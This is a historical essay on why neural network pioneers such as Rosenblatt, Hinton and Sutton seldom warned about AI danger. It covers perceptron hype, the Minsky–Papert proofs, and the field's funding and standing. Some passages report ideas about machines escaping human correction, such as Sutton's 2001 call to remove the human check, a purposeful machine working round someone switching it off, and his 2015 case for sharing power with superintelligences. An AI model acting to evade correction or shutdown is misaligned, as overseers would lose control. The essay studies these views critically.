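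Selman credited much of the change to deep neural networks, and added that nobody had predicted this advance because many researchers had moved away from networks. His recollection is subject to hindsight, but it agrees with what he and Horvitz wrote in 2009. The panel's reassurance seems to have depended partly on the pace of progress, yet much of the field had stopped following the method that was about to change that pace. Ng attended and was working on that method. The interim report does not attribute views to individual members, so it does not show whether he disagreed.

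### Hinton from 1983 to 2012

In 1983 the journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton for an article on AI in the Winter 1984 issue of The Wilson Quarterly. Neural networks were then outside the mainstream, and the demonstration of backpropagation that revived them did not come until 1986. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) remembers Hinton energetically saying "massive parallelism", meaning that many simple units work at the same time. He describes the Hinton he met as an "ebullient advocate for a maverick AI research program" and contrasts him with the sombre figure who now warns of extinction.

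Wright does not mention any talk of danger in that conversation. His memory of it is more than forty years old, although he reread his article in 2023. The omission is still some evidence that Hinton gave no warning, because Wright's subject is how differently Hinton sounds now. He had good reason to mention an early warning, which would have been either the best anecdote in the piece or enough to ruin its premise. But he was asking whether the approach would work, and he may never have raised the subject of danger. In the email interviews of 2011, by contrast, the interviewer asked researchers about risk directly.

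Wright also suggests why Hinton might have had little to warn about. In 1983 most people in AI, Wright included, assumed that a machine could use language well only if people built the meanings of words into it. Today's language models instead learn to handle meaning by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. This possibility was implicit in Hinton's approach, but Wright is not sure that Hinton saw it clearly. If Hinton didn't, he was confident that networks were the way to build real intelligence without having a definite picture of what they would do. This is Wright's guess, though, and he is making it knowing how the technology turned out.

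Hinton's attitude to military funding in these years has not been checked, nor has what he said about danger in the 1990s and 2000s. The same is true of public remarks by other important network researchers: Bengio, LeCun, John Hopfield, Terrence Sejnowski, Paul Werbos, Shun-ichi Amari and Teuvo Kohonen. Their interviews and popular essays may contain warnings, reassurances or nothing on the subject, so it would be a mistake to assume that any of them said nothing about danger until someone has looked.

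Hinton's clearest statement about the distant future came just after this period, in an online course on neural networks that he taught in autumn 2012 (his *Biographical Information* page gives the year). The slides for the final lecture (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*) include a short talk called "The fog of progress", which argues that nobody can predict the field's long-term future.

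The argument starts with a driver following another car at night. In clear air the light received from the tail-lights falls with the square of the distance. Fog also absorbs a fixed fraction of the light over each stretch of road, so its effect compounds:

brightness ∝ (1/d²) × e^(−d/L)

Here d is the distance to the car in front, and L is the distance over which the fog cuts the light by a factor of about 2.7. Hinton's slides leave out L and give only the exponential term for long distances, which is the part that matters there. The figures below assume L is 100 metres and show how many times fainter the lights are than at 10 metres.

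| Distance | In clear air | In fog |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 4 | 4.4 |
| 100 m | 100 | about 250 |
| 1,000 m | 10,000 | about 200 million |

At 20 metres the fog makes too little difference to matter, but a driver who relies on the same rule at long range expects to see a car that is invisible. The slide reads "This kills people." Hinton thought that exponential progress had a similar effect on forecasts. Everyone could guess what would be in the next iPhone, but further ahead "our perception of the future hits a wall", so the long-term future of neural networks was "a total mystery". He was willing to look five years ahead, and thought it highly probable that big, deep networks would do amazing things in that time, which they did.

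A fair objection to the analogy is that an exponential is easy to predict for anyone who knows that it is one. A driver who understood fog could calculate how faint the lights would be at a kilometre, and people had been extrapolating the exponential growth of computing power for decades. The example shows that the wrong model fails at long range, not that every model does. Hinton's conclusion can still hold, but it needs the further premise that nobody knows what machines will be able to do with a given amount of computing power. That was certainly true in 2012. The same set of slides includes one headed "Why convolutional neural networks are doomed", written in the year when a convolutional network from Hinton's own group won the ImageNet contest. Such networks dominated image recognition for years afterwards.

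Even if the argument succeeds, it does not favour silence, because a long-term future that is a total mystery may include catastrophe. A sensible driver slows down in fog, and in Hinton's own example the people who die are those who assumed the road ahead was like the road nearby. The slides do not include that conclusion. They also do not support the AAAI panel's advice to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, since nobody could know that if the long-term future were a mystery.

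Hinton still compares forecasting to looking through fog. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting* quotes him making the comparison after his 2024 Nobel Prize, when he was already warning of catastrophe. He now says we can see clearly only one or two years ahead. Since he has kept this view of forecasting while speaking often about danger, it alone cannot explain why he said little about danger earlier.

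### Sutton on handing over responsibility

In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, the first of four short online essays dated November 2001, Sutton (2001) argued that AI had neglected its "essential objective", which was to hand responsibility for the AI system's decisions and organisation to the system itself. His silence about danger is more telling than its absence from a paper on one algorithm, because he was writing about the purpose of the whole field.

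Sutton was writing about who should look after a machine's knowledge, such as "what a bagel looks like", though out of context his words sound like a plan for machines to take charge. Some of that knowledge will inevitably be wrong, and in the systems of 2001 a person usually had to find and fix the mistakes. Sutton's objection was the practical one that a system dependent on manual tuning cannot grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads.

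Sutton's example was chess. Many early programs contained rules about which moves to make in which positions. As programmers added rules, the rules interacted in unexpected ways, and the programs became brittle. Programs that searched through possible moves did better, because the search showed whether a move was good. But Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, still judged positions with a formula that people had tuned. Sutton preferred TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that used a neural network and improved its own way of judging positions.

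In the essays that followed, he turned this into the principle that an AI can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. If a robot identifies chairs only by comparing what it sees with stored pictures, a person has to tell it when it is wrong. If it can also try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded, it can correct its own idea of a chair. In general, the machine predicts what will happen, acts, and compares the result with the prediction.

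This is a good way to handle ordinary malfunctions. A robot that stops classifying something as a doorway after failing to walk through it is safer than one that keeps walking into the wall until an engineer corrects it. Sutton had a reasonable case that large systems maintained by hand were unreliable.

The tests Sutton described do not answer Wiener's concern, because they check a machine's beliefs about the world but not its goals. Sutton wrote that the machine would combine its knowledge to achieve "whatever are the goals of the AI", and did not discuss where those goals would come from or who would notice if they were wrong. Wiener's bottle factory could pass all of the tests by predicting its output, measuring it and improving its predictions. It could still bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than he wanted, and better knowledge would only help it make them faster.

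Wiener and Sutton both recognized that people have a limited ability to understand and check machines. Wiener warned in 1960 that people may not understand a fast machine in time to correct it. Sutton observed that a system whose knowledge people must check can be no larger than people can understand, but he saw this limit as an obstacle to progress. His remedy was to stop relying on the human check, which Wiener was afraid of losing. Nothing in the essays suggests that Sutton saw any tension here.

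Sutton came close to the subject again a week later, in the essay dated 19 November. He argued that the essence of purpose is varying the means while the end stays fixed, and he borrowed an illustration from the psychologist William James. An air bubble rising through water stays trapped under an upturned jar, but a frog in the same position keeps trying things until it finds a way round. A worried reader might ask what a machine with this kind of purpose would do if the obstacle were a person trying to switch it off. Sutton was explaining what a mind is and did not raise that question. None of the four essays mentions danger.

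An essay on what is wrong with AI was a natural place to mention danger, so the omission is fairly good evidence that Sutton did not regard danger as one of the field's main problems in 2001, though he may have considered it. A better test may be Verena Heidrich-Meisner's 2009 interview with him for the German journal Künstliche Intelligenz, which is cited in Wikipedia's *Richard S. Sutton*. What he said in it about the future, if anything, also remains unchecked.

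In his 2015 slides *Creating Human-level AI*, Richard Sutton argued that people who tried to enslave superintelligent machines would make them adversaries, and should share power with them instead, even though "conventional humans will be less important". Ten years later, in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*, he called concerns about AI "overblown" and said he was disappointed that fellow researchers were helping to demonise their own field.

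## How the perceptron episode made bold claims costly

The perceptron episode may partly explain why neural network researchers avoided talking about danger, though it probably explains less than the field's popular history suggests. According to this explanation, the perceptron's publicity in 1958 and the attack on it in 1969 embarrassed the field and taught people to distrust anyone who credited neural networks with great powers. Researchers may therefore have avoided warning that a machine could take over, since the warning would credit it with such powers.

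### What the Navy showed reporters

On 7 July 1958 the Office of Naval Research, which funded the perceptron, presented it to reporters at the US Weather Bureau near Washington. Rosenblatt had not yet built the machine, so he simulated it on the bureau's $2 million IBM computer. According to *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), the program read punched cards with a square on the left or right. After 30 or 40 cards it could tell left from right, and it got 97 out of 100 correct.

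This task suited the perceptron unusually well. Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for his thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). He explains that the perceptron compared pictures by how much they overlapped, not by their shape. Squares on the left overlap one another but don't overlap squares on the right. Olazaran thinks the program would have failed to separate squares from triangles if both were scattered over the two halves. Rosenblatt was more hopeful, and predicted that a small perceptron trained on 100 squares and 100 circles would classify a new one correctly 85% of the time. But this also relied on overlap, since a new square would probably cover some of the same points as one of the 100 old ones.

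The newspapers reported much grander things, and it is worth separating who claimed what.

| Claim | Who made it | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| The computer would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious | The Navy, according to the New York Times | None |
| Brains could reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious | Rosenblatt, according to the same article | Possible "in principle" |
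| Later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech | Rosenblatt, according to a second Times article | Translation needed a further, "difficult" step |
| The perceptron was the first serious rival to the human brain | Writers at The New Yorker | It "strikes us" as one |
| The perceptron was a Frankenstein monster | Headline writers | None |

The first two claims are almost the same, except that Rosenblatt qualified his with "in principle" and the Navy's was an expectation. Either a Navy official or the reporter dropped the qualification. Dobson and Mosteirin conclude that it is unclear who oversold the perceptron.

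The Navy wanted the attention. Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding, told Olazaran that a government organisation needs publicity to keep its public support. Yet Yovits seems to have been more careful with words than Rosenblatt. Rosenblatt told The New Yorker that his colleague disapproved of "loose talk" about mechanical brains and preferred to speak of a self-organizing system, but added that "between you and me, that's precisely what any brain is."

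Rosenblatt also made at least one extravagant claim in his own writing. In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, written for his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that the world was about to see the birth of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The Christian Science Monitor printed nearly the same words. The reporter seems to have got them from Rosenblatt, though Dobson and Mosteirin treat them as the reporter's mistake. Rosenblatt had in mind a modified perceptron whose memory traces faded over time. Nobody had built one, but he believed he had proved that it would sort any environment into meaningful classes without a teacher. By 1962 he was listing excessive dependence on outside supervision among the simple perceptron's problems.

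In the same article he wrote that nobody should expect practical applications soon, and that speculation about automatic translators and robot space passengers could not yet be evaluated. His sober and extravagant claims appeared within a few pages of each other, and newspapers preferred the extravagant ones.

The Mark I had 400 light sensors, 512 middle units and 8 output units, and it learned to recognise letters of the alphabet. Rosenblatt's former student Nagy (2011) points out in *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor* that commercial machines had already been reading letters for several years. The Mark I was new because it learned to do this from its mistakes. This was an important result, but it was unlikely to excite anyone who had been promised a conscious robot.

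### Rosenblatt's complaint

Coverage of the perceptron raised the idea of a dangerous machine mainly in headlines. One was "Shades of Frankenstein!" Another, in a Tulsa, Oklahoma, newspaper, was "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks".

Rosenblatt was still annoyed about this three years later. In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), dated March 1961, he gave three reasons for the hostility to his programme. First, his preliminary reports had lacked mathematical rigour. Second, the press had handled the announcement with the "sense of discretion of a pack of happy bloodhounds", and headlines like Tulsa's "were hardly designed to inspire scientific confidence". Third, and perhaps most significant in his view, critics mistook a brain model for an engineering project.

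Rosenblatt was complaining about lost credibility, and did not discuss whether a thinking robot might be dangerous. After the press coverage, he had an obvious reason not to bring up monsters himself, though he did not think the press was his biggest problem.

Some of Rosenblatt's critics seem to have held the publicity against him. Olazaran quotes an unnamed scientist who told the AI historian Pamela McCorduck that Rosenblatt was "a press agent's dream" and "a real medicine man". Yovits recalled that many people at MIT thought Rosenblatt mainly wanted press coverage, and disparaged everything he did. But another computer scientist told McCorduck that Rosenblatt had charmed at least as many people as he irritated.

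### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky had attended high school with Rosenblatt, and around 1960 the two argued at conferences in debates that colleagues remembered as entertaining to watch. From about 1963, Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out mathematically what perceptrons could not do, and they published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*.

The best-known example is exclusive or (XOR), the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single neuron cannot do this because each weight alone must reach a threshold above zero, so the two together exceed it when both inputs are on, and it wrongly answers 1. Training cannot help because no weights give the right answer for every input.

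Adding one hidden unit solves the problem. Both inputs feed the output with weight 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. When one input is on, the output's total is 1, which exceeds its threshold, so it comes on. When both are on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output stays off.

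Network researchers knew about the XOR limitation before 1969. Olazaran found that a 1961 review of the field by J. K. Hawkins gave XOR as an example of what a network with a single trainable layer could not do. The proof of this limitation covers only a neuron connected directly to its inputs. Rosenblatt's perceptron had a middle layer with fixed connections, and if one of the middle units happens to respond to both inputs together, the perceptron can compute XOR. Rosenblatt had even proved that for any way of sorting pictures into two classes, some perceptron can do it. But his proof used one middle unit for every possible picture, which for 400 on-off sensors means 2⁴⁰⁰ units, or more than 10¹²⁰.

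Minsky and Papert asked what a perceptron could do if each middle unit was connected to only a small part of the picture. They proved that a perceptron can compute whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one middle unit is connected to every point. XOR is this task with two points.

They also considered whether a perceptron could tell if a figure is all in one piece. The proof is easiest to follow for middle units that each see only a small patch. Take a long figure in two pieces, with ends so far apart that no middle unit sees both. Draw it so that altering either end joins the pieces, but altering both separates them again. Call the perceptron's threshold t and its total for the original figure S, and suppose that altering the left end changes the total by a, and altering the right end changes it by b. To get the first three figures right, the perceptron needs:

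S < t, S + a ≥ t and S + b ≥ t

So a and b are both positive, and S + a + b is greater than t. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the fourth figure as in one piece. This is the XOR argument again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

These theorems do not apply to networks with more than one trainable layer. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension" to such networks "is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and acknowledged that someone might find a powerful learning theorem for deeper networks. Backpropagation eventually showed that their judgement was wrong, although the method lacked the guarantee of success that Rosenblatt had proved for the simple perceptron.

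### How people read the book

Many people took *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were not worth pursuing. In an article in *Social Studies of Science*, Olazaran argues that this reading became official because symbolic AI was establishing itself as the legitimate approach.

At the time, network researchers read Minsky and Papert's book very differently. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, so a model of human perception doesn't need to either. He also said that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. Bernard Widrow, who led a rival neural network project at Stanford, told Olazaran that the things Minsky and Papert proved impossible were "pretty much irrelevant", because his group was already working on more complicated networks.

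Widrow's answer would be more convincing if those networks had worked. He also told Olazaran that his group had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train more than one layer and never succeeded. By about 1965 he was moving to adaptive antennas, where the same learning rule worked very well. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute got stuck on the same problem and turned to a robot called Shakey. Olazaran argues that the case against networks was not compelling in itself. That seems right about the conjecture, but it understates how much trouble researchers had with a real technical problem.

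Two of the main groups had left before the book came out, which matters for the argument about hype. Widrow said he left because he could not train the networks, and did not mention being punished for boasting.

### Why a warning could sound like a boast

Neural network researchers came to remember the episode as a punishment for boasting. Olazaran quotes a short history of the field that Cruz wrote in 1988, during the boom in neural networks. Cruz wrote that the claims made for the perceptron were overblown, that the overselling had caused "a lengthy setback", and that current researchers should avoid this danger "at all costs". Olazaran disputes this history, partly because Rosenblatt had openly listed his machine's limits. But even if the story was wrong, it could affect what researchers said if they believed it.

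Researchers still remembered the perceptron episode in 2015, when deep learning was well established. That year, Léon Bottou gave a talk, *Perceptrons Revisited*, in which he reread Minsky and Papert for what they had written about the "extinction cycles" of cybernetics and machine learning.

To warn that neural networks might escape control, a researcher had to claim that they could become very capable. After the perceptron, colleagues associated such claims with showmanship, and funding agencies had reason to discount them. A worried researcher who spoke up would have sounded like the 1958 newspaper stories about the perceptron, and might well have decided to say nothing.

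A network researcher could have given a warning without making a forecast, by saying that present machines were feeble but that a successful one would be hard to control. I. J. Good wrote about what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, and Norbert Wiener based much of his argument on a program that played checkers. But a network researcher might understandably not have trusted a newspaper to report such a warning accurately, since Rosenblatt had qualified his claims with "in principle" and it had helped him little.

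### Testing the explanation

In the summer of 1958, Rosenblatt was making the boldest claims in the field, and nobody had yet punished him for anything. He began his magazine article with science fiction, announced a machine with human qualities and went on to robot passengers in space, but he did not mention danger. He is the best test of whether fear of overclaiming kept network researchers quiet about danger, and that fear does not explain his silence.

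Geoffrey Hinton was enthusiastically promoting neural networks when Robert Wright interviewed him in 1983, yet Wright's account doesn't include any warning either. Hinton was evidently willing to make large claims for an unfashionable method, so wariness of hype is a poor explanation for any silence about the risks.

Symbolic AI also got into trouble for promising too much. In 1970 a Life magazine article about Shakey, by then a symbolic AI project, quoted Minsky as forecasting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and one of incalculable powers soon after. According to the article, scientists also expected diplomats to hand over their judgement to computers. Minsky denied the quotations and the Stanford researchers criticised the article heavily, much as Rosenblatt had complained about the bloodhounds. But one of them, Charles Rosen, told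 Olazaran that the article contained a lot of rubbish but was good in some ways, and that "we got a lot of notoriety from it!"

In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and found that its results had fallen well short of its promises. Olazaran links Lighthill's report to a general cut in robotics funding in the 1970s, which also affected the robot Shakey.

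Yet a reputation for overclaiming did not stop leading people in symbolic AI from discussing machines that might displace humans. Minsky had raised the question of control in 1966, and he returned to the subject after the Life article. In 1994 he asked in Scientific American whether robots would inherit the earth, and answered that they would, as our children. Donald Michie, the leading figure in the British research that Lighthill criticised, had asked other researchers about takeover in a survey at about the time of Lighthill's report. These examples do not show widespread alarm, and Minsky's 1994 answer was cheerful.

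The comparison is not quite fair, since Lighthill's report was British and Minsky worked at MIT, in the mainstream of American AI. Symbolic AI lost funding and some credibility in the 1970s, but it remained what most people meant by AI. Minsky could speculate about robots inheriting the earth and still be taken seriously as a scientist. Network researchers in 1975 were in a much weaker position, and the same remark might have confirmed their colleagues' suspicion that they were not serious scientists. The damage a bold claim did to a researcher's reputation may therefore have depended on who made it.

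Wariness of hype is a plausible reason for a worried network researcher to have kept quiet, especially one with little standing to lose. It does not explain why people like Rosenblatt, who were willing to make extravagant claims, made them only about the benefits. The writings of Rosenblatt and Cruz also contain no direct testimony for this explanation. Both worried that exaggeration would discredit the field, but neither said that he had held back a warning.

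## How low standing and scarce funding shaped what researchers said

For most of the time from the mid-1960s to 2012, neural network researchers had less money and respect than their rivals. Their low standing may help to explain why they rarely discussed danger, since people struggling to show that a machine works have little reason to discuss what might happen if it works too well. How low their standing was depends on the decade and on who was judging.

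### Measuring the field's standing

By the late 1970s the perceptron was a relic. The physicist David Tank told Smithsonian magazine that, as a doctoral student at Cornell, he went to a pig roast whose host had one of the Rosenblatt laboratory's experimental machines gathering dust in a barn.

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, tried to measure the influence of neural networks by counting citations. In February 2018 they collected two sets of publications from Web of Science, an index of scientific papers. One set had 106,278 publications that used neural network terms such as "perceptron", "backprop" or "deep learning", and the other had 65,522 that used symbolic AI terms such as "expert system" or "theorem prover". They compared the number of cited publications in the two sets for each period from 1935 to 2005. Neural networks led during the cybernetics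 years, symbolic AI from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks again from the mid-1990s.

The last result is surprising, because Cardon and colleagues also describe 1995 to 2007 as a terrible time for network researchers, when conferences refused their papers and hardly any institution supported them. But the chart compares networks only with symbolic AI, which was collapsing. By the early 1990s researchers had almost stopped using the term "artificial intelligence". Network researchers were now competing mainly with other people in machine learning, especially those working on support vector machines, a statistical method for sorting examples into classes. Cardon and colleagues also mapped the 100 authors cited most in papers on AI, and Vladimir Vapnik, who helped to invent support vector machines, appears on the same side as Hinton and LeCun. So network researchers in 2000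 could be unable to publish even though the chart shows networks ahead of symbolic AI.

Another limitation is that the chart starts in 1935, more than twenty years before anyone used the word "perceptron", so its early part presumably counts older works that later papers cite. That makes it a better record of which ideas lasted than of what people thought of them at the time.

*Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 Microsoft paper by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, says that neural networks were extremely popular in the early 1990s but had been out of favour for the previous five years. It reports that in 2000 the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. Support vector machines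 and two other statistical methods had a positive correlation.

Simard and colleagues do not give the size of the correlation, and it does not prove prejudice, since the papers that used the older method may have been weaker. But their own results suggest that networks were at least competitive. On a standard test of handwritten digits, their network and the best support vector machine both misread 0.6% of the digits after training on a set enlarged with simple distortions. With a more elaborate kind of distortion, the network's error fell to 0.4%, the best result reported up to then.

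Stories about rejected papers should also be compared with the normal rejection rate. NIPS accepted 198 of 717 submissions in 2003, or about 28%, according to Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2003 Venue Overview*. At that rate, a group that submitted four papers of average quality would have all four rejected about 27% of the time (0.72⁴ ≈ 0.27), even if the reviewers had nothing against its method.

### How the field survived after the mid-1990s

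Critics of neural networks in these years objected above all that training them was not a "convex" problem. An error measure E is convex if it is shaped like a single bowl. For any two settings of the weights, u and v, the error halfway between them is then no greater than the average of their errors:

E((u + v)/2) ≤ (E(u) + E(v))/2

Training a support vector machine is like going downhill in a bowl, which always leads to the bottom. A network with a hidden layer has no such guarantee, because its error surface is not bowl-shaped. Suppose a well-trained network has two hidden units that do different jobs. Swapping the two units, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so both settings have the same low error. Halfway between the two settings, the hidden units have identical weights, and the network can do no more than a network with one hidden unit. Its error there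 is generally higher, which could not happen in a bowl. Training could therefore get stuck in a hollow, called a local minimum, when much better weights existed elsewhere.

The critics' mathematics was correct, but it mattered less than they thought. Bengio wrote in Scientific American in 2016 that most local minima in large networks are nearly as good as the best possible setting, which he and his colleagues had established only the year before. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that experimental results, rather than theorems, had eventually persuaded people.

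Cardon and colleagues interviewed three French researchers anonymously about the lean years. One, who worked on computer vision, remembered that when LeCun came to the laboratory as a visiting professor, somebody had to volunteer to have lunch with him because nobody wanted to go. He also said that nobody could publish a paper on neural networks until 2010. That can't be literally true, since about a dozen of the 47 influential conference papers from 2008 to 2010 that Birhane and colleagues studied were about neural networks. But perhaps five laboratories in the world could get deep networks to work, he said, and his own had tried and failed, which was a good reason for the scepticism.

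The small group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had one main supporter, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) reports that Hinton joined CIFAR in 1987 as a fellow in its first programme, "Artificial Intelligence, Robotics & Society". In 2004 he, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start another programme, "Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception", which he led for ten years. Its stated aims were to understand how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. The funding was modest, but it gave researchers a place to exchange ideas when conferences were turning them away.

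Hinton's group also renamed its subject "deep learning", which made rival methods sound shallow by comparison. Hinton has described the renaming as a conspiracy to rebrand an unpopular field. Cardon and colleagues say the researchers who revived networks in 1986 had likewise chosen the name "parallel distributed processing" to escape the bad reputation of "connectionism". Researchers who renamed their subject to get a hearing clearly cared about how it sounded, and would have had an obvious reason not to associate it with the end of humanity.

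This account of the lean years comes largely from the researchers who eventually succeeded and the organisation that funded them. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* complains that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton "heavily cite each other" and argues that inventors should get credit even when others popularise their work. The account also omits the banks and physics laboratories that kept using neural networks. Their staff did not need CIFAR or a new name for neural networks, and they had no obvious reason to fear conference reviewers.

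### From low standing to silence

Low standing could have kept neural network researchers from discussing catastrophic risk. They had to spend their time proving that networks worked, and their careers depended on sceptical reviewers. Nobody asked such a marginal field about its dangers, and anyone who raised the subject unasked would have lost credibility.

Plenty of testimony supports the first two steps. Bernard Widrow, who had led a neural network project at Stanford in the 1960s, wrote in 1988 that the field "has to prove its worthiness" by solving important problems better than other methods could. Bengio said in Deep Dojo's *Firsthand history of deep learning* that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on networks, because they feared reviewers would reject their papers. He said some reviewers did, on the grounds that people no longer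 worked on neural nets.

Fear of reviewers can explain what researchers put in conference papers, but they also wrote for other readers. In 2001, Richard Sutton published essays online, where he did not need a reviewer's approval. He criticised the whole field of AI but did not mention danger.

It is harder to establish whether anyone asked neural network researchers about danger, because an interview that never took place leaves no record. The 2009 Asilomar panel is some evidence that they were not asked, since it asked researchers about danger but did not include Hinton, LeCun, Bengio or Sutton. But it met only a few years before 2012, so it provides little evidence about earlier decades.

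No direct testimony supports the last step, the loss of credibility. Bengio and the French researchers describe fear of rejection for working on networks, but none of them says he considered warning the public and decided against it. The documented part of the explanation therefore accounts for what researchers worked on and wrote about, but the explanation of why they rarely discussed danger remains an inference.

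### The boom of the late 1980s

Between about 1987 and 1993, neural network researchers had money and public attention. If a lack of money and attention had kept them quiet about danger, some should have started talking about it then. Attendance at their main meetings shows how suddenly their situation changed.

| Meeting | People attending |
|---|---|
| Santa Barbara, 1985 | 60 |
| Snowbird, Utah, April 1986 | 160 |
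| San Diego, June 1987 | 1,500 to 2,000 |
| San Diego, July 1988 | 2,200 |

Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT's business school estimated that the number of network researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Most were new to the subject. When a speaker at Snowbird in 1986 mentioned Widrow's work from 1963, Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody in the room knew him. The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reported that industry was spending millions of dollars on networks and that popular courses were turning students away. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* counted more than 100 companies in the business and predicted computer loan officers and bond traders.

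Some accounts of these years are much gloomier. Graeme Hirst, a colleague of Hinton's, says in Toronto Global's *The Toronto Region AI Origin Story* that when Hinton arrived in Toronto in 1987, most people in AI thought networks "were going nowhere". In January 2026 the Financial Times described the field LeCun entered in the 1980s as practically dead and taboo. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) objects that Bell Labs still hired LeCun.

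Both accounts can be right, because they concern different groups of people. When Rappa and Debackere surveyed 700 network researchers in 1990, about a third had come from electrical engineering, a fifth from physical science and only 18% from computer science. Networks could be booming among engineers and physicists while many people in AI still looked down on them. Tomaso Poggio, a vision researcher at MIT, joked in 1987 that a virus infected brain scientists every twenty years and made them uncritically enthusiastic about a new idea. His examples were perceptrons in the 1960s and, most recently, connectionism.

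MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) is the best record of what officials wanted to know. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, commissioned it, and Widrow directed it. Its panels heard about 250 presentations from October 1987 to February 1988, and many of the field's leading researchers spent those months answering questions for DARPA. Barto and Sutton served on the theory panel, and Hopfield and Rumelhart helped plan a research programme.

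The questions were about usefulness. The study's four formal objectives were to find possible uses for networks in military systems, to assess the existing technology, to work out what further technology was needed and to draw up a five-year plan. The physicist Richard Feynman asked three questions that the panels then repeated throughout:

- What good are neural networks?
- How do you know that?
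- What other techniques could do the same job, and how well do they work?

During the boom, officials asked neural network researchers a great many questions about what the field could do for them. These were good questions for a funding agency, but none of them would lead anyone to discuss whether people could control a network that worked extremely well.

The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, or about $49 million a year. DARPA approved $33 million. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that this would last 17 months, The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* said two years, and a later report said 28 months. Even over 17 months, the funding comes to only about $23 million a year, less than half the proposed rate. A deputy director at DARPA called the programme a gamble, because theory could not show that large networks would succeed where small ones had done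 little.

Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official who sponsored the study, made the most dramatic claim of the boom. According to the trade newspaper EE Times, he told the San Diego conference in July 1988 that the technology they were about to embark on was "more important than the atom bomb". A month earlier, he had written more cautiously in the study's foreword that, in his personal view, networks would provide "the next major advance in computing technology".

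As reported, Lupo's comparison of neural networks with a weapon that could destroy cities was a claim about their importance, though it sounds like a warning. He worked on automatic target recognition for smart weapons, and he was telling an audience of researchers that his agency should pay for their work. He funded network research rather than doing it himself. Even so, his comparison gave everyone at the conference an easy opportunity to ask whether neural networks might be dangerous too, and there is no sign that anyone did.

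The study's introduction says that the greater the promise of a new line of research, the more people tend to imagine it opening "pathways to both Utopia and dystopia". This comes in a passage about hyperbole, so the writers were treating fear of networks, like excessive hope, as exaggeration. Widrow complains in his overview that extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over the field and make scientists distrust it. Together, the two passages are the closest thing to evidence that a warning would have damaged a researcher's credibility, because talk of dystopia would have counted as the kind of hype that made the field look bad.

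During the boom, network researchers clearly talked more about the importance of their work, but they do not seem to have talked more about its dangers. This conclusion is provisional, because a proper test would have to include popular books of the time, such as *Cognizers* by R. Colin Johnson and Chappell Brown, which were more likely to discuss danger than a report to the Pentagon. The boom is also an imperfect test, because the researchers had regained money and attention but not the respect of many colleagues in AI. It still counts against the simple idea that they would have discussed danger if they had been better funded and better known.

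### Did network researchers have less to lose?

Low standing could equally have made people more outspoken, because a researcher whose papers reviewers already reject and whom colleagues avoid has little reputation left to protect. Hugo de Garis, a marginal figure who worked on neural networks and predicted catastrophe, seems to be an example.

A toy calculation shows how low standing could have either effect. Suppose standing runs from 0 to 1, and the chance of losing it by saying something outlandish is 1 minus standing, since people forgive the eminent more readily. The expected loss is then:

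expected loss = standing × (1 − standing)

In an invented example, an outcast with a standing of 0.1 and a celebrity with 0.9 can each expect to lose 0.09, while someone in the middle, with 0.5, can expect to lose 0.25. This suggests that the people with most reason to be careful are those who have some respect and could easily lose it. That description fits Bengio's students, who needed published papers to get jobs, better than it fits a tenured professor like Hinton. A professor might still have kept quiet for his students' sake, though this is conjecture.

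The leaders of the field were willing to confront their critics. When NIPS refused their papers in 2007, they organised an unofficial session and bused participants to the Hyatt hotel in Vancouver. Cardon and colleagues describe LeCun's talk there, "Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?" He told the machine learning community that its attachment to convexity, which the group called "convexitis", was holding it back, and that if experiments showed something that theory couldn't guarantee, the theory was inadequate.

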